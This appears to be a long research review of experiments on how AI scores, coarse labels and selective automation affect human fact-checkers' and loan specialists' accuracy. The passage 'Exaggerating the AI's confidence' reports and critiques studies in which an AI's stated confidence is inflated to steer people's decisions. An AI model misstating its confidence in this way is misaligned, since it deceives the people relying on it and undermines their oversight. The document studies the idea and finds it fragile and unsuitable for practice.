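Amin and colleagues criticise the method for relying on an assumption that such overlap typically violates. In the fact-checking data, how much this mattered depended on which conditions were compared. The July curve predicted that showing the full score would add 6.2 percentage points over no disclosure, and the September curve predicted 5.5, but the actual gain was only 3.5. A designer using either curve to decide whether to show a score at all would have overestimated its value by more than half.

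The predictions for labels were much better, probably because each label groups statements with fairly similar scores. Participants who saw 0.24 were right 73% of the time, as predicted, and those who saw 0.81 were right 78% of the time, compared with the predicted 79%. A simpler method is to assume that people are as accurate on each group of statements as they are without the AI's score. It would have predicted 61% and 74%, missing most of the improvement on statements the AI scored below 0.40.

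### Three numbers instead of colours

In the three-label display, which the researchers call "stoplight", participants saw 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81 in place of the exact score, with no colours or phrases such as "likely true". The comparison therefore isolates the effect of showing three possible values instead of many.

With a real traffic light, reviewers might take in a colour faster than a number, which could help them, but they would also have to guess what the colour meant. Participants in the experiment knew that 0.81 meant an 81% chance, whereas someone who sees a green light might take it to mean 65% or 99%. Either mistake would change how much weight the reviewer gave the signal, and the experiment provides no evidence on how often people make such mistakes.

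The no-disclosure display still showed participants the base rate, so they knew that about two in three statements were true. People who didn't know this might have been less accurate.

### What another designer would need

Agarwal and colleagues' curve describes laypeople checking politically neutral statements, so a bank or hospital would have to measure its own. This takes three kinds of data:

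- **Scored cases with known outcomes.** The designer uses these to calibrate the AI and to find out how common each score is. The cases should resemble those that reviewers will see. A bank has a problem here because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.
- **Decisions made under full disclosure.** Reviewers must have seen the exact, calibrated score and had their usual information and incentives. An organisation that shows three labels has accuracy at only three probabilities, too few to reveal the shape of the curve. Past records can also mislead if, for instance, the most experienced reviewers received all the cases with middling scores.
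- **Enough decisions at each probability.** Agarwal and colleagues planned for a standard error of at most two percentage points in each of 21 equal ranges of scores. At an accuracy of 62%, that takes about 600 independent decisions per range, and more if the same few people make them all. Halving the standard error takes four times as many.

Rare scores are the main difficulty. In the fact-checking data, only about one statement in eight had a score below 0.40, so most of the 45,030 decisions added little to that part of the curve. In July, the payments for correct answers alone came to about $11,600. A designer running a new experiment can save money by giving reviewers more of the rare cases, then using the normal mix to predict overall accuracy.

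With these data, the designer can estimate the curve, test whether it is convex and calculate the best cut-offs for any number of labels. Having some reviewers work without the score would also let the designer check how far their evidence overlaps with the AI's. Accuracy dropped between July and September, which is a reason to finish with a trial that compares the chosen display with the full score over the same period.

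## Why reviewers gained little from the score, and when to automate instead

Fact-checkers who saw the AI's exact score were about as accurate overall as the AI alone, because they were more accurate than it when the score was between 0.33 and 0.69 and less accurate outside that range. An organisation that may let the AI settle some cases alone can therefore improve accuracy by sending fact-checkers only the cases within that range.

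### Choosing who decides each case

For a case with probability x, such an organisation has three options. It can show x to a reviewer, who will be right with probability V(x). It can answer "true" without a reviewer and be right with probability x, or answer "false" and be right with probability 1 − x. The best it can do is therefore:

W(x) = max(V(x), x, 1 − x)

Selective automation follows directly from this formula. The reviewer decides wherever V(x) is the largest of the three, and the AI decides everywhere else. These are four points on the curve that Agarwal and colleagues measured in July:

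| AI assessment (x) | Reviewer correct, V(x) | AI correct | W(x) | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% | 76% | AI answers "false" |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% | 62% | Reviewer |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% | 64% | Reviewer |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% | 81% | AI answers "true" |

An ideal reviewer never does worse than the AI, so for that reviewer W equals V and automation cannot raise accuracy. Automation can help accuracy only if reviewers fail to make full use of the AI's information.

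If V is convex, W is too, because the highest of several convex curves is convex. Pooling scores then never helps. The designer should use the exact assessment to decide who handles each case, and show it to reviewers for the cases they handle.

### What automation added

In September, Agarwal and colleagues tested two policies with automation alongside the three displays without it. Under one, the AI settled every statement with a score below 0.33 or above 0.69, and participants saw the exact score for the rest. Under the other, participants saw no individual scores and knew only that 57% of the statements they received were true.

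Participants judged only the statements that were not automated. For the rest, the researchers estimated accuracy from the AI's calibrated scores and counted the time as zero.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Reviewer time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, full score on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Automation, no score on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
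| Reviewers decide all, full score | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Reviewers decide all, three labels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Reviewers decide all, no score | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Automation with the full score was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having people make every decision with the same score, and 1.6 points more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance (p < 0.001 for both). Automation also cut the time people spent on 100 statements from about 74 minutes to 33.

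When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing reviewers its scores for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). Without automation, showing the score added 3.5 points.

### Why the score adds so little to the remaining cases

V varies only from about 62% to 69% between 0.33 and 0.69. More importantly, it curves little around the scores reviewers would receive, and the benefit of disclosure comes from that curvature.

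The score helps reviewers mostly by separating probably true statements from probably false ones, and automation has already dealt with those. For two statements with scores of 0.50 and 0.65, a reviewer who sees both scores is right 62% and 67% of the time, or 64.5% on average. A reviewer who sees only the average score, about 0.57, is right 64% of the time, so showing the exact scores adds half a point. For scores of 0.24 and 0.81, average accuracy is 76% with the exact scores but roughly 63% with only their average of about 0.53, a loss of 13 points.

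Hiding the scores changes which cases the AI should decide. For a statement with a score of 0.35, a reviewer who sees that score is slightly more accurate than the AI. A reviewer who sees only 0.57 will lean towards "true" even though the statement is probably false, so the AI should decide it. The lower boundary for automation therefore rises from 0.33 to about 0.39. The upper boundary hardly moves, from 0.69 to 0.68, because leaning towards "true" is the right tendency for statements near it. Reviewers then handle about a third of all statements, compared with about 45% when they see scores, so the policy without scores takes less of their time.

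A more elaborate system could ask reviewers for their own probability estimates and have an algorithm combine them with the AI's. To estimate how well this could work, Agarwal and colleagues trained a statistical model on participants' slider positions and the AI's scores. The model was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for automation with scores, so asking people for their estimates would have added almost nothing in this task. It would also have given reviewers who wanted to sway the result a reason to exaggerate.

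Participants had all the information this model used, so perfect reasoning would have made them at least as accurate. Across both stages, participants with the full score were right 73.3% of the time, two percentage points less than the model. Faulty weighing of the evidence therefore caused at least 7.7% of their errors.

### Too much faith in one's own evidence

With some further assumptions, participants' slider positions can show whether they gave the AI too little weight because they distrusted it or because they trusted themselves too much. The sliders already suggest overconfidence. Of the statements that July participants marked as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they marked as certainly true, 16% were false.

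To measure each bias, Agarwal and colleagues started with the display that gave no individual scores. Everyone saw the same figure there, so differences in slider positions reflected only people's own evidence. The researchers then calculated how often the statements at each position were true. If 80% of the statements that people put at 0.95 were true, for example, the evidence behind that position supported a probability of 0.80.

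The researchers next took the decisions made with exact scores and matched slider positions to participants' own evidence by rank. For example, among statements with a score of 0.8, a participant whose evidence for "true" is stronger than 90% of the others' should also place the slider higher than 90% of the others do. This matching shows where people put the slider for any combination of their own evidence and the AI's score. The researchers compared these positions with how often statements with the same combination were true.

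Participants responded to the AI's score almost as strongly as they should have, but far too strongly to their own evidence. The researchers then calculated how accurate they would have been without each bias:

| Bias removed | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neglect of the AI | 0.1 points |
| Overconfidence in one's own evidence | 1.7 points |
| Both | 2.2 points |

A simpler model shows roughly how large these biases are. It assumes that people raise the odds from each source to some power before combining them, where a power of 1 is correct. Participants' powers were about 0.8 for the AI's score and 1.6 for their own evidence. Suppose the AI's figure is 0.75, or odds of 3, and a search that is right 70% of the time points to "false".

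- With correct weights, the odds of "true" are 3 × 3/7, or about 1.3, and the answer is "true".
- With only the AI underweighted, they are about 1.03, and the answer is still "true".
- With only the search overweighted, they are about 0.77, and the answer becomes "false".

The decomposition wasn't preregistered. It assumes that all participants combine evidence in the same way, and that the score affects the quality of their own evidence only through the effort the researchers measured. Another experiment weakly supports the same conclusion. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that when an AI acted as adviser, people whose self-confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy more often relied too little on the AI (a correlation of 0.34) and made less accurate final decisions (−0.22). These correlations are modest and don't show that miscalibration caused the errors.

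The remedy depends on the source of the bias. Telling these fact-checkers how good the AI is would probably help little, since they already gave its score nearly the right weight. Showing them how often their own confident answers are wrong is more promising, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test any training. Professionals may instead need to be told how good the AI is, since earlier work found that radiologists distrust AI.

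### Less checking, but hardly worse evidence

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. Averaged over all statements, though, showing the full score reduced time per statement by only about 8% compared with showing no score. The share of statements for which people said they had used an outside source fell from 69% to 63%. Replacing the full score with three labels did not get people to check more.

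Agarwal and colleagues examined whether less checking mattered by estimating how often people's own evidence alone would have pointed to the right answer. The table compares showing the full score with showing no score, with standard errors in brackets.

| AI assessment | Change in time | Change in how often people's own evidence was right |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | −4.4 seconds (1.7) | −2.7 points (1.3) |
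| 0.25 to 0.75 | −1.0 seconds (0.8) | +0.2 points (0.4) |
| Above 0.75 | −7.0 seconds (0.8) | −0.3 points (0.4) |
| All statements | −3.7 seconds (0.6) | −0.1 points (0.2) |

The only clear loss was on statements the AI rated very likely to be false, which were rare. People saved the most time on statements scored above 0.75, with almost no loss in the quality of their evidence. Selective automation removes most of the problem because reviewers no longer see the scores that discourage checking.

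### Exaggerating the AI's confidence

If people give the AI too little weight, a designer could make it sound more confident than it is. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks, including dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. Participants gave an answer, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, which was roughly calibrated.

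The researchers first used several thousand such decisions to model when people change their minds and by how much. People changed their response only about half the time. The researchers then searched for the adjustment to the stated confidence that would most improve final answers. The adjustment never changed which answer the AI favoured, but it raised the confidence shown and avoided figures close to 50%.

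Among new participants in the UK, exaggerated confidence raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 points on identifying cities, compared with honest confidence. In the US experiments, the gains were larger on tasks where the advice was more accurate, as one would expect when people follow advice more often.

However, participants answered only 32 questions and never learned whether an answer was right, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's responses don't change over time. They accept that the method can mislead users and say it is unsuitable for practical use.

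Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen in fact-checking if people did notice. They imagined a naive designer who assumes that people will always react to a displayed figure as they did when it was the AI's real score. Under that assumption, the best plan is to show 1 whenever the real score is 0.75 or higher, and 0 whenever it is 0.32 or lower. The designer expects 74.7% accuracy, nearly as good as automation.

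Once people learn how the display works, accuracy falls to 73.3%, just below the 73.5% predicted for honest scores. A displayed "1" then means only that the AI scored the statement 0.75 or higher, so the exaggerated score is in effect a coarse label. It no longer corrects their bias, and it hides differences between cases, which lowers accuracy when V is convex.

People can quickly learn to interpret an AI's confidence if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 participants to judge whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone. When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten of 50. Some participants also learned to read an AI that was more confident when it was more likely to be wrong, though 44% of that group did not.

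The task made learning unusually easy. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, had no evidence of their own to weigh, and could in principle have reached 97%. Reviewers who rarely learn the outcome might be misled by exaggeration for much longer, so it is a poor basis for a system they are supposed to oversee.

### What algorithmic triage leaves out

Computer scientists have studied how to divide cases between people and machines, which they call algorithmic triage. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, applied it to photographs of the retina, which show whether a patient with diabetes needs to see a specialist. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time, and the algorithm about 4%. The researchers trained two more models to predict how likely the doctors and the algorithm were to misjudge each photograph. They gave the algorithm the photographs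 on which it had the greatest advantage and used the time this saved the doctors to get more opinions on the rest. This reduced the error rate to about 3.5%.

Raghu and colleagues also allow for an organisation that considers a machine's mistake worse than a person's. They could still identify 44% of the photographs as ones on which the algorithm made no errors, so automating those would be worthwhile however heavily its errors counted. The fact-checking AI had a much smaller advantage. At a score of 0.81, it was wrong 19% of the time, while participants were wrong 21% of the time. If an AI error counted as more than about 1.1 human errors, people should decide those statements.

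In this approach, a doctor's error rate depends on the photograph and the effort put into it, but not on what the doctor believes about the incoming photographs. Raghu and colleagues used grades that doctors had already given, so the doctors could not react to the new mix of cases.

Agarwal and colleagues show how this can distort a forecast. Suppose the AI is allowed to settle only statements it considers true, and it settles all those with a score above 0.58. People judge the rest without seeing any scores. Triage would predict that they are right 61.2% of the time, which was their accuracy on the same statements when mixed with all the others. The accuracy curve predicts 65.3%, because people who know that the AI has removed the likely true statements will be more willing to answer "false". When the AI settles confident cases at both ends, both methods predict 64% for the middle group,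 where the share of true statements is still close to that in the whole collection.

Agarwal and colleagues did not test the one-sided policy, and their prediction assumes that reviewers know the new mix. Reviewers who don't know it can perform worse. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without telling them how many of each to expect. When half the images were smooth, participants classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, this fell to 62%. After a long run of identical answers, people seem to have doubted themselves and switched, often wrongly, though the evidence for this explanation is exploratory.

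Lopsided mixes are likely in practice, because an AI tends to be least sure about the kinds of case it has rarely seen. Pesenti and colleagues trained three standard systems on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed the target condition. When the systems passed roughly a tenth of all cases to people, those included between 38% and 48% of the positive cases. An organisation that automates selectively should therefore tell reviewers what share of the cases they receive is likely to be positive, and update the figure when the AI or the cut-offs change.

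### What changes with a much better AI

If V stays the same, a designer can predict the effect of a new AI without another experiment by changing only the distribution of scores in the calculation. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements. The GPT-4o figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from the same smaller sample.

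| AI | AI decides all | Reviewers decide all, full score | Best policy with automation | Share sent to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, people who saw the scores were predicted to do slightly better than the AI alone. With Sol and web search, leaving every decision to people would lower accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. The best policy still sends people about one statement in seven, but this improves accuracy by less than half a percentage point over Sol alone. Most of these statements have scores near 0.33 or 0.69, where people and the AI are about equally accurate.

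Agarwal and colleagues give no three-label prediction for the newer model. But if V is convex, reviewers' accuracy with labels cannot exceed the 83.0% predicted with the full score, so no choice of labels would bring them up to the accuracy of Sol alone.

Sol may be better than these figures suggest. The researchers asked it to state a probability, and it often gave rounded figures, which lose information. Asking GPT-4o for a probability in the same way reduced its accuracy from 73.3% to 67.5%. When the researchers rechecked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share held for all its errors, Sol would be wrong on about 5% of statements, though a sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate. But Sol might have found the database of answers online, which would make it look better than it is.

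The forecast's least certain assumption is that people would be as accurate at each score as they were with GPT-4o. GPT-4o had no web access, so a participant's search could add new information, but Sol can run the same searches. If Sol still scores a statement at 0.5 after searching, people would probably struggle to settle it too, and their accuracy at that score could be well below the 62% measured in July 2024. The small remaining gain from sending statements to people could then disappear. People may also have become more willing to follow a confident AI since July 2024, which would reduce the loss from letting them decide. A designer can check both possibilities by measuring V again with the new model's scores.

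## Experiment: a yes-or-no signal against the full score in lending

Fact-checkers did about equally well with exact scores and with three labels, but loan specialists did better with a yes-or-no signal than with the full score. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment in October and November 2024, specialists were right 73.8% of the time when the signal showed whether the AI's probability of repayment was above 50%, and 69.8% when they saw the probability itself.

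### The task

The 149 participants worked in the United States as loan officers, underwriters or processors. All had at least a year's experience, and the average was 12 years. The researchers recruited about two thirds through LinkedIn and Indeed and a quarter through Prolific, where they added checks to exclude people who falsely claimed to work in lending.

Each participant judged ten practice applications without help and then 50 more, ten under each of five displays in random order. The applications were real ones from Home Credit, an international consumer lender that had recorded whether each borrower paid on time. Participants saw the size of the loan, the yearly payment, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and months in their current job. The AI had all of this information and more, as participants were told in the instructions.

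One display showed nothing from the AI and another showed its probability of repayment. The other three showed only whether the probability was above or below a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70, for example "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50". Participants earned ten cents for each correct decision, whether they approved a borrower who repaid or refused one who did not. Because these rewards were equal, the AI-only cut-off is 50, which according to the theory is the best boundary between two labels.

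The model had an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.79. This means that, given a randomly chosen borrower who repaid and a randomly chosen borrower who did not, the model gives the higher score to the one who repaid 79% of the time. Guessing would give 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.

Home Credit knows the outcome only for loans it granted, so every applicant in the experiment had already passed one lender's review. An unscreened pool of applicants would include more weak cases.

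### Accuracy under the five displays

The table shows the difference between each display and the yes-or-no signal at 50, with standard errors in brackets. The last column compares decisions about the same application, so no display looks better just because it happened to appear with easier cases.

| Display | Share correct | Gap in points | Gap for the same applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, cut-off 50 | 73.8% | – | – |
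| Exact probability | 69.8% | −4.0 (1.7) | −2.9 (1.4) |
| Yes or no, cut-off 30 | 68.8% | −5.0 (1.7) | −4.0 (1.4) |
| No AI | 67.8% | −6.0 (1.7) | −5.7 (1.4) |
| Yes or no, cut-off 70 | 66.6% | −7.2 (1.7) | −5.8 (1.4) |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI 82%. Specialists who saw the exact probability scored 12 points lower than if they had always followed the AI, and not significantly better than with no AI. The yes-or-no signal with a cutoff at 50 closed about a third of that 12-point gap.

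Someone who always follows a signal set at 30 approves applicants with only a 40% chance of repaying, and someone who always follows one set at 70 refuses applicants with a 60% chance. Neither signal did better than the exact probability, so a lender that chose its cut-off carelessly could lose as much as a good cut-off would gain.

### How certain the gain is

Dreyfuss and Hoong registered two main tests in advance, one of which compared the signal at 50 with the exact probability. The sample was smaller than the 300 participants they first planned for in *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2024), and the AEA RCT Registry shows that they later cut the target to 150. Using the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 0.7 to 7.3 points, or 0.2 to 5.6 points when comparing decisions about the same applications.

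Those standard errors may be wrong. Decisions by the same person, or about the same application, tend to be similar, and researchers usually allow for this by clustering the standard errors. Dreyfuss and Hoong do not mention clustering in their results table, and the standard errors there match what you get by treating all 7,450 decisions as independent. The correct ones could be larger or smaller. Everyone used all five displays, so differences in general ability largely cancel out, but differences in how people react to a display do not. If the standard error were 1.5 points instead of 1.4, the 2.9-point estimate would just miss the usual 5% threshold for significance.

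Another weakness is the small number of loans. The regressions' fit statistics imply that all the participants judged the same 50 or so applications, under varying displays. A different 50 might have produced a different gap. The AI also seems to have done unusually well on this set. If the scores of good and bad borrowers both follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.79 corresponds to an accuracy of about 75% when two thirds of applicants repay, well below the AI's 82% here. On a more typical set, specialists would have less to gain from following the AI, so a label that led them to follow it would probably help less.

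The label beat the exact probability in each of the five blocks of ten decisions, so its advantage was not confined to early or late decisions. Among the 96 participants from LinkedIn and Indeed, whose experience is the least open to doubt, the gap was again 4.0 points. It shrank to 1.8 points when the comparison was limited to the same applications, and neither gap was significant in this smaller group. The best estimate is a gain of a few points, but the true gain could be close to zero.

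### Where the label helped

The gain came mostly from applications the AI was unsure about. The table covers decisions in which participants gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's signal. These made up about four fifths of all decisions for the displays that used the AI.

| AI's probability of repayment | Correct with no AI | Correct with exact probability | Correct with yes or no at 50 |
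|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33 | 81% | 87% | 91% |
| 34 to 66 | 61% | 58% | 66% |
| 67 to 100 | 70% | 75% | 78% |

The theory of pooling predicts roughly this result. With the label, an application scoring 55 gets the same "yes" as applications scoring 80 and 95, which is enough to change some specialists' minds.

Pooling should slightly reduce approvals of the strongest applications, and the reduction was small. Participants approved 86% of applications scored above 66 when they saw the label and 87% when they saw the exact probability. The three-point difference in accuracy in the bottom row arose mainly because the label happened to appear with slightly more borrowers who repaid, so it is weak evidence about the displays.

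Participants still overrode the label often. They generally followed it if their own estimate of the chance of repayment was between about 40% and 90%, and relied on their own estimate outside that range. They also took the cut-off into account, approving more of the applicants labelled "yes" when the cut-off was higher.

Most participants approved applicants they thought had more than a 50% chance of repaying and refused the rest, as the payments encouraged them to. Their errors therefore came mainly from how they judged that chance. Among applications with the same AI score, participants' own estimates did not help predict repayment, so they should have given those estimates no weight, but they gave them considerable weight.

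### Time and preferences

Participants took 42.6 seconds per application with the signal at 50, about three seconds (7%) less than with the exact probability. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.042). They seemed to take even longer without the AI, but the times varied too much for a firm comparison.

At the end, participants chose what they wanted to see for two further decisions. Of the 149 participants, 69 chose the exact probability, 45 a yes-or-no signal with a cut-off they set themselves, and 35 no AI. Many of those who chose the signal set the cut-off above 50, which Dreyfuss and Hoong link to lenders' habit of looking for clearly good applicants.

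These choices are a poor guide to what helps. Half of the people who had earned the most with a yes-or-no signal asked for the exact probability, and only 31% asked for the yes-or-no signal. Ten decisions per display are also too few to tell which display suits a particular person.

The researchers also asked how much of the ten-cent reward participants would give up for each kind of help. Those who chose the yes-or-no signal would pay 3.8 cents per case for it. But the signal at 50 raised accuracy by six percentage points over no AI, worth 0.6 cents per case, and even following the AI perfectly would have been worth only 1.4 cents. Participants who chose the exact probability were inconsistent, offering 2.5 cents for it but 3.1 cents for the yes-or-no signal they had turned down. These answers show that people like simple help, but they don't reliably measure how much it is worth to them.

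### Differences between people

Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the label helped some groups more than others, but the evidence is weak. When the label replaced the exact probability, men gained 4.8 points and women 1.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Men did gain significantly more than women when the label was compared with no AI, and Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that men are more willing to rely on the AI. But men also started lower. They were right 65% of the time without the AI, compared with 70% for women, and both groups reached about 75% with the label.

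Less experienced specialists gained 4.0 points from the switch and more experienced ones 2.1, again not a significant difference.

Another comparison concerns people who discount information because it comes from a machine. Participants read that 10% of a factory's bicycles are defective and that an inspector, who is right 75% of the time, has marked one as defective. They estimated the chance that the bicycle was actually defective, then answered the same question about an AI inspector with the same record. The correct answer is 25% both times, so a lower answer for the AI is a sign of distrust.

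Participants who scored low on this measure of trust in the AI did 4.4 points better with the label than with the exact probability. The others did 2.7 points worse, though that loss could be chance. The pattern fits the theory, since a label should help most where people discount the AI. But the second group had only 36 people, and judging by the standard errors, the difference between the groups is on the edge of significance. The low-trust group, with 113 people, must also include many who treated the two inspectors alike.

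The experiment gave less support to correlation neglect, the paper's main theoretical example. People who double-counted overlapping evidence in a separate puzzle did not gain significantly more from the label. The puzzle involved guessing a bucket's weight, so it may not capture how the same people read loan applications.

### Personal cut-offs

If people use the AI differently, each might do best with a different cut-off. Dreyfuss and Hoong fitted a statistical model that estimates, for each specialist and display, how strong the specialist's own impression must be before they override the AI. Because each person made at most ten decisions with each display, the model also draws on the behaviour of similar people. The researchers then simulated everyone's decisions on 1,000 new applications.

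In the simulation, 55% of specialists did best with the cut-off at 50, 30% with 70 and 15% with 30. Giving each person their best cut-off raised predicted accuracy by 2.5 points over using 50 for everyone. This gain is a model's forecast, whereas Dreyfuss and Hoong measured the four points. The forecast depends on people behaving as the model predicts from a handful of their past choices.

In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) describe a second experiment, designed as a two-stage trial with 200 to 300 loan specialists. Each specialist's decisions in the first stage set their personal cut-off. In the second stage, half the specialists get their own cut-off, a quarter get the universal one, and a quarter get one of the displays that did best in the first stage. The trial was due to finish in June 2025. Its registry entry, last updated in May 2025, lists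 it as under way and gives no results.

The lending study is now in a working paper series, according to MIT Sloan's page *Ruru Hoong*. A newer abstract on Dreyfuss's website reports the same main finding but no longer mentions personal cut-offs.

### Why fact-checkers and loan specialists differed

The two experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Lending | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
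| Reviewers | Loan specialists | Members of the public |
| Useful knowledge the AI lacked | None | Some |
| Coarse display | Yes or no | One of three probabilities |
| Gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's | In most cases | No |
| Accuracy with the exact score, compared with the AI alone | 12 points lower | About the same |
| Gain from labels over the exact score | 4.0 points, or 2.9 for the same applications | 0.2 points |

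Agarwal and colleagues point to the second row. The specialists knew nothing useful that the AI did not, so overriding it was, on average, a mistake. Any display that led them to follow the AI on more of the doubtful applications was likely to help. Fact-checkers did have useful knowledge to add when the AI was unsure, so a label that made them follow it more often would have prevented some errors and caused others.

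The best display also depends on the designer's goal. When Agarwal and colleagues rescored their data by how often people agreed with the AI, whether or not it was right, the best display was the two-way signal mentioned earlier, with a cut-off close to 0.5. The rescored curve is therefore not convex.

A made-up example shows why people agree with the AI more often when they see labels. Suppose 60% of people answer "true" when they see a score of 0.55, 83% when they see 0.75 and 90% when they see 0.95. The share rises quickly at first and then flattens, since it cannot pass 100%. If half the statements score 0.55 and half score 0.95, people who see exact scores agree with the AI 75% of the time. If all the statements have the same label, which implies 0.75, agreement rises to 83%.

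More agreement does not guarantee more accuracy, however, even when people have no useful knowledge of their own. If that were true of the people in this example, exact scores would lead them to be right 51% of the time at 0.55 (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45) and 86% of the time at 0.95, or 68.5% on average. With the label, they would be right only 66.5% of the time, because it raises agreement at 0.55, where agreeing barely improves accuracy, and lowers it at 0.95, where agreeing improves accuracy a great deal.

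So the rescoring shows that changing the goal can reverse which display is better for the same people with the same habits, but not that labels would have made the fact-checkers more accurate if they had known less. In lending, the extra agreement on applications with middling scores raised accuracy because the label barely reduced agreement on those with high scores.

The specialists also had far more to gain from a label. A label can only recover accuracy that reviewers lose by misusing the score, and the specialists lost 12 points that way. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that their fact-checkers lost at least two points by weighing the evidence incorrectly.

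### What the data can and cannot separate

The wording "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50" sounds like an instruction to approve, whereas fact-checkers saw a plain figure such as 0.81. This wording cannot explain the gain by itself, because the signals at 30 and 70 used the same words and did no better than the exact probability. It could still have added to the effect at 50, where the implied instruction was right. Testing this would require showing some specialists the average probability of each group instead of "yes" and "no", which no condition did.

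The lending experiment had no three-label display, so its results can't be compared directly with those for the traffic light in fact-checking. A middle label would probably have been a poor choice for these specialists, because it would have left them to use their own judgment on the applications where that judgment was weakest. For scores from 34 to 66, they were right 61% of the time without the AI and 66% with the yes-or-no signal. The instructions for the second experiment include a three-label display with cut-offs at 50 and 70, which should provide a better test.

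Professionals may trust their own judgment more than laypeople do, and so discount an exact score more heavily. Neither experiment can test this, because no laypeople judged the loans and no professionals checked the facts. The comparison by years of experience does not clearly support the idea.

**Forming an opinion first.** In most of their decisions, specialists made their own estimate first, which may have made them more reluctant to accept the AI's figure. Dreyfuss and Hoong randomly varied whether people did this and found no significant effect on how many loans they approved or on their average final estimate. But both averages could stay the same even if people stuck more closely to their first opinions, refusing more applicants they disliked and approving more they liked. Comparing accuracy under each display would be more informative.

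The results may also conflict less than they appear to, because sampling error alone could plausibly account for the difference between them. The gain was 2.9 points in lending and 0.2 points in fact-checking, a difference of 2.7 points with a standard error of about 1.5. Chance is a less likely explanation if we use the unadjusted four-point gain.

The difference in what reviewers knew is the explanation with the strongest support in theory, and it would be fairly easy to test. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which reviewers have information the AI lacks, such as interviews with applicants. If exact scores work as well as the label when specialists have information to add, the overlap between what reviewers and the AI know would explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

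## Experiments on less precise or withheld AI advice

Several experiments varied how much reviewers could learn from an AI but did not compare exact scores with labels. Some gave reviewers a worse AI, and others withheld some or all of its output. These experiments still allow a rough check of the shape of the accuracy curve, V, because that requires only reviewers' accuracy at a few levels of AI confidence.

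### A worse AI for recruiters

For the 2022 field experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter judged 44 job applications, deciding whether the applicant's maths ability was above a certain level. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. One group worked without AI. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or over 99% of the time, and learned its accuracy from the instructions. The first 12 applications were for practice, so the results cover only the last 32.

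| AI's accuracy | Recruiters correct | Seconds per application | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 | – |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30 | 53% |
| 85% | 74.4% | 19 | 74% |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent nearly 40% less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, which fits the theory that people check less when advice seems reliable. But they took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the difference arose because the 75% AI slowed people down. A second measure of effort, the number of clicks recruiters made to open parts of an application, did not differ significantly between the 85% and 75% groups.

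The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point advantage of the 75% AI could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters averaged 7.37 with the 75% AI and 7.16 with the 85% AI on a ten-point scale that also accounted for their confidence, a borderline significant difference.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% AI would have done better alone than with either group's help. Besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the worse one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes, so the wording may have affected how hard people worked. Collins expects a repeat of the experiment to show the same difference in time, but not in accuracy.

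The results allow a rough check of whether V is convex. Suppose half the applicants were good enough and each AI made both kinds of error equally often. A recommendation to interview then implies a probability of 0.75 from one AI and 0.85 from the other, and having no AI implies 0.5. Recruiters scored 72.3% at 0.5 and 74.4% at 0.85, and a straight line between those scores gives 73.8% at 0.75. If V is convex, the score at 0.75 should be no higher than that. Recruiters scored 75.4%, which is 1.6 points higher, but the difference is about one standard error, so V could still be convex. The two AIs may also have made their mistakes on different applicants, in which case the same curve would not apply to both.

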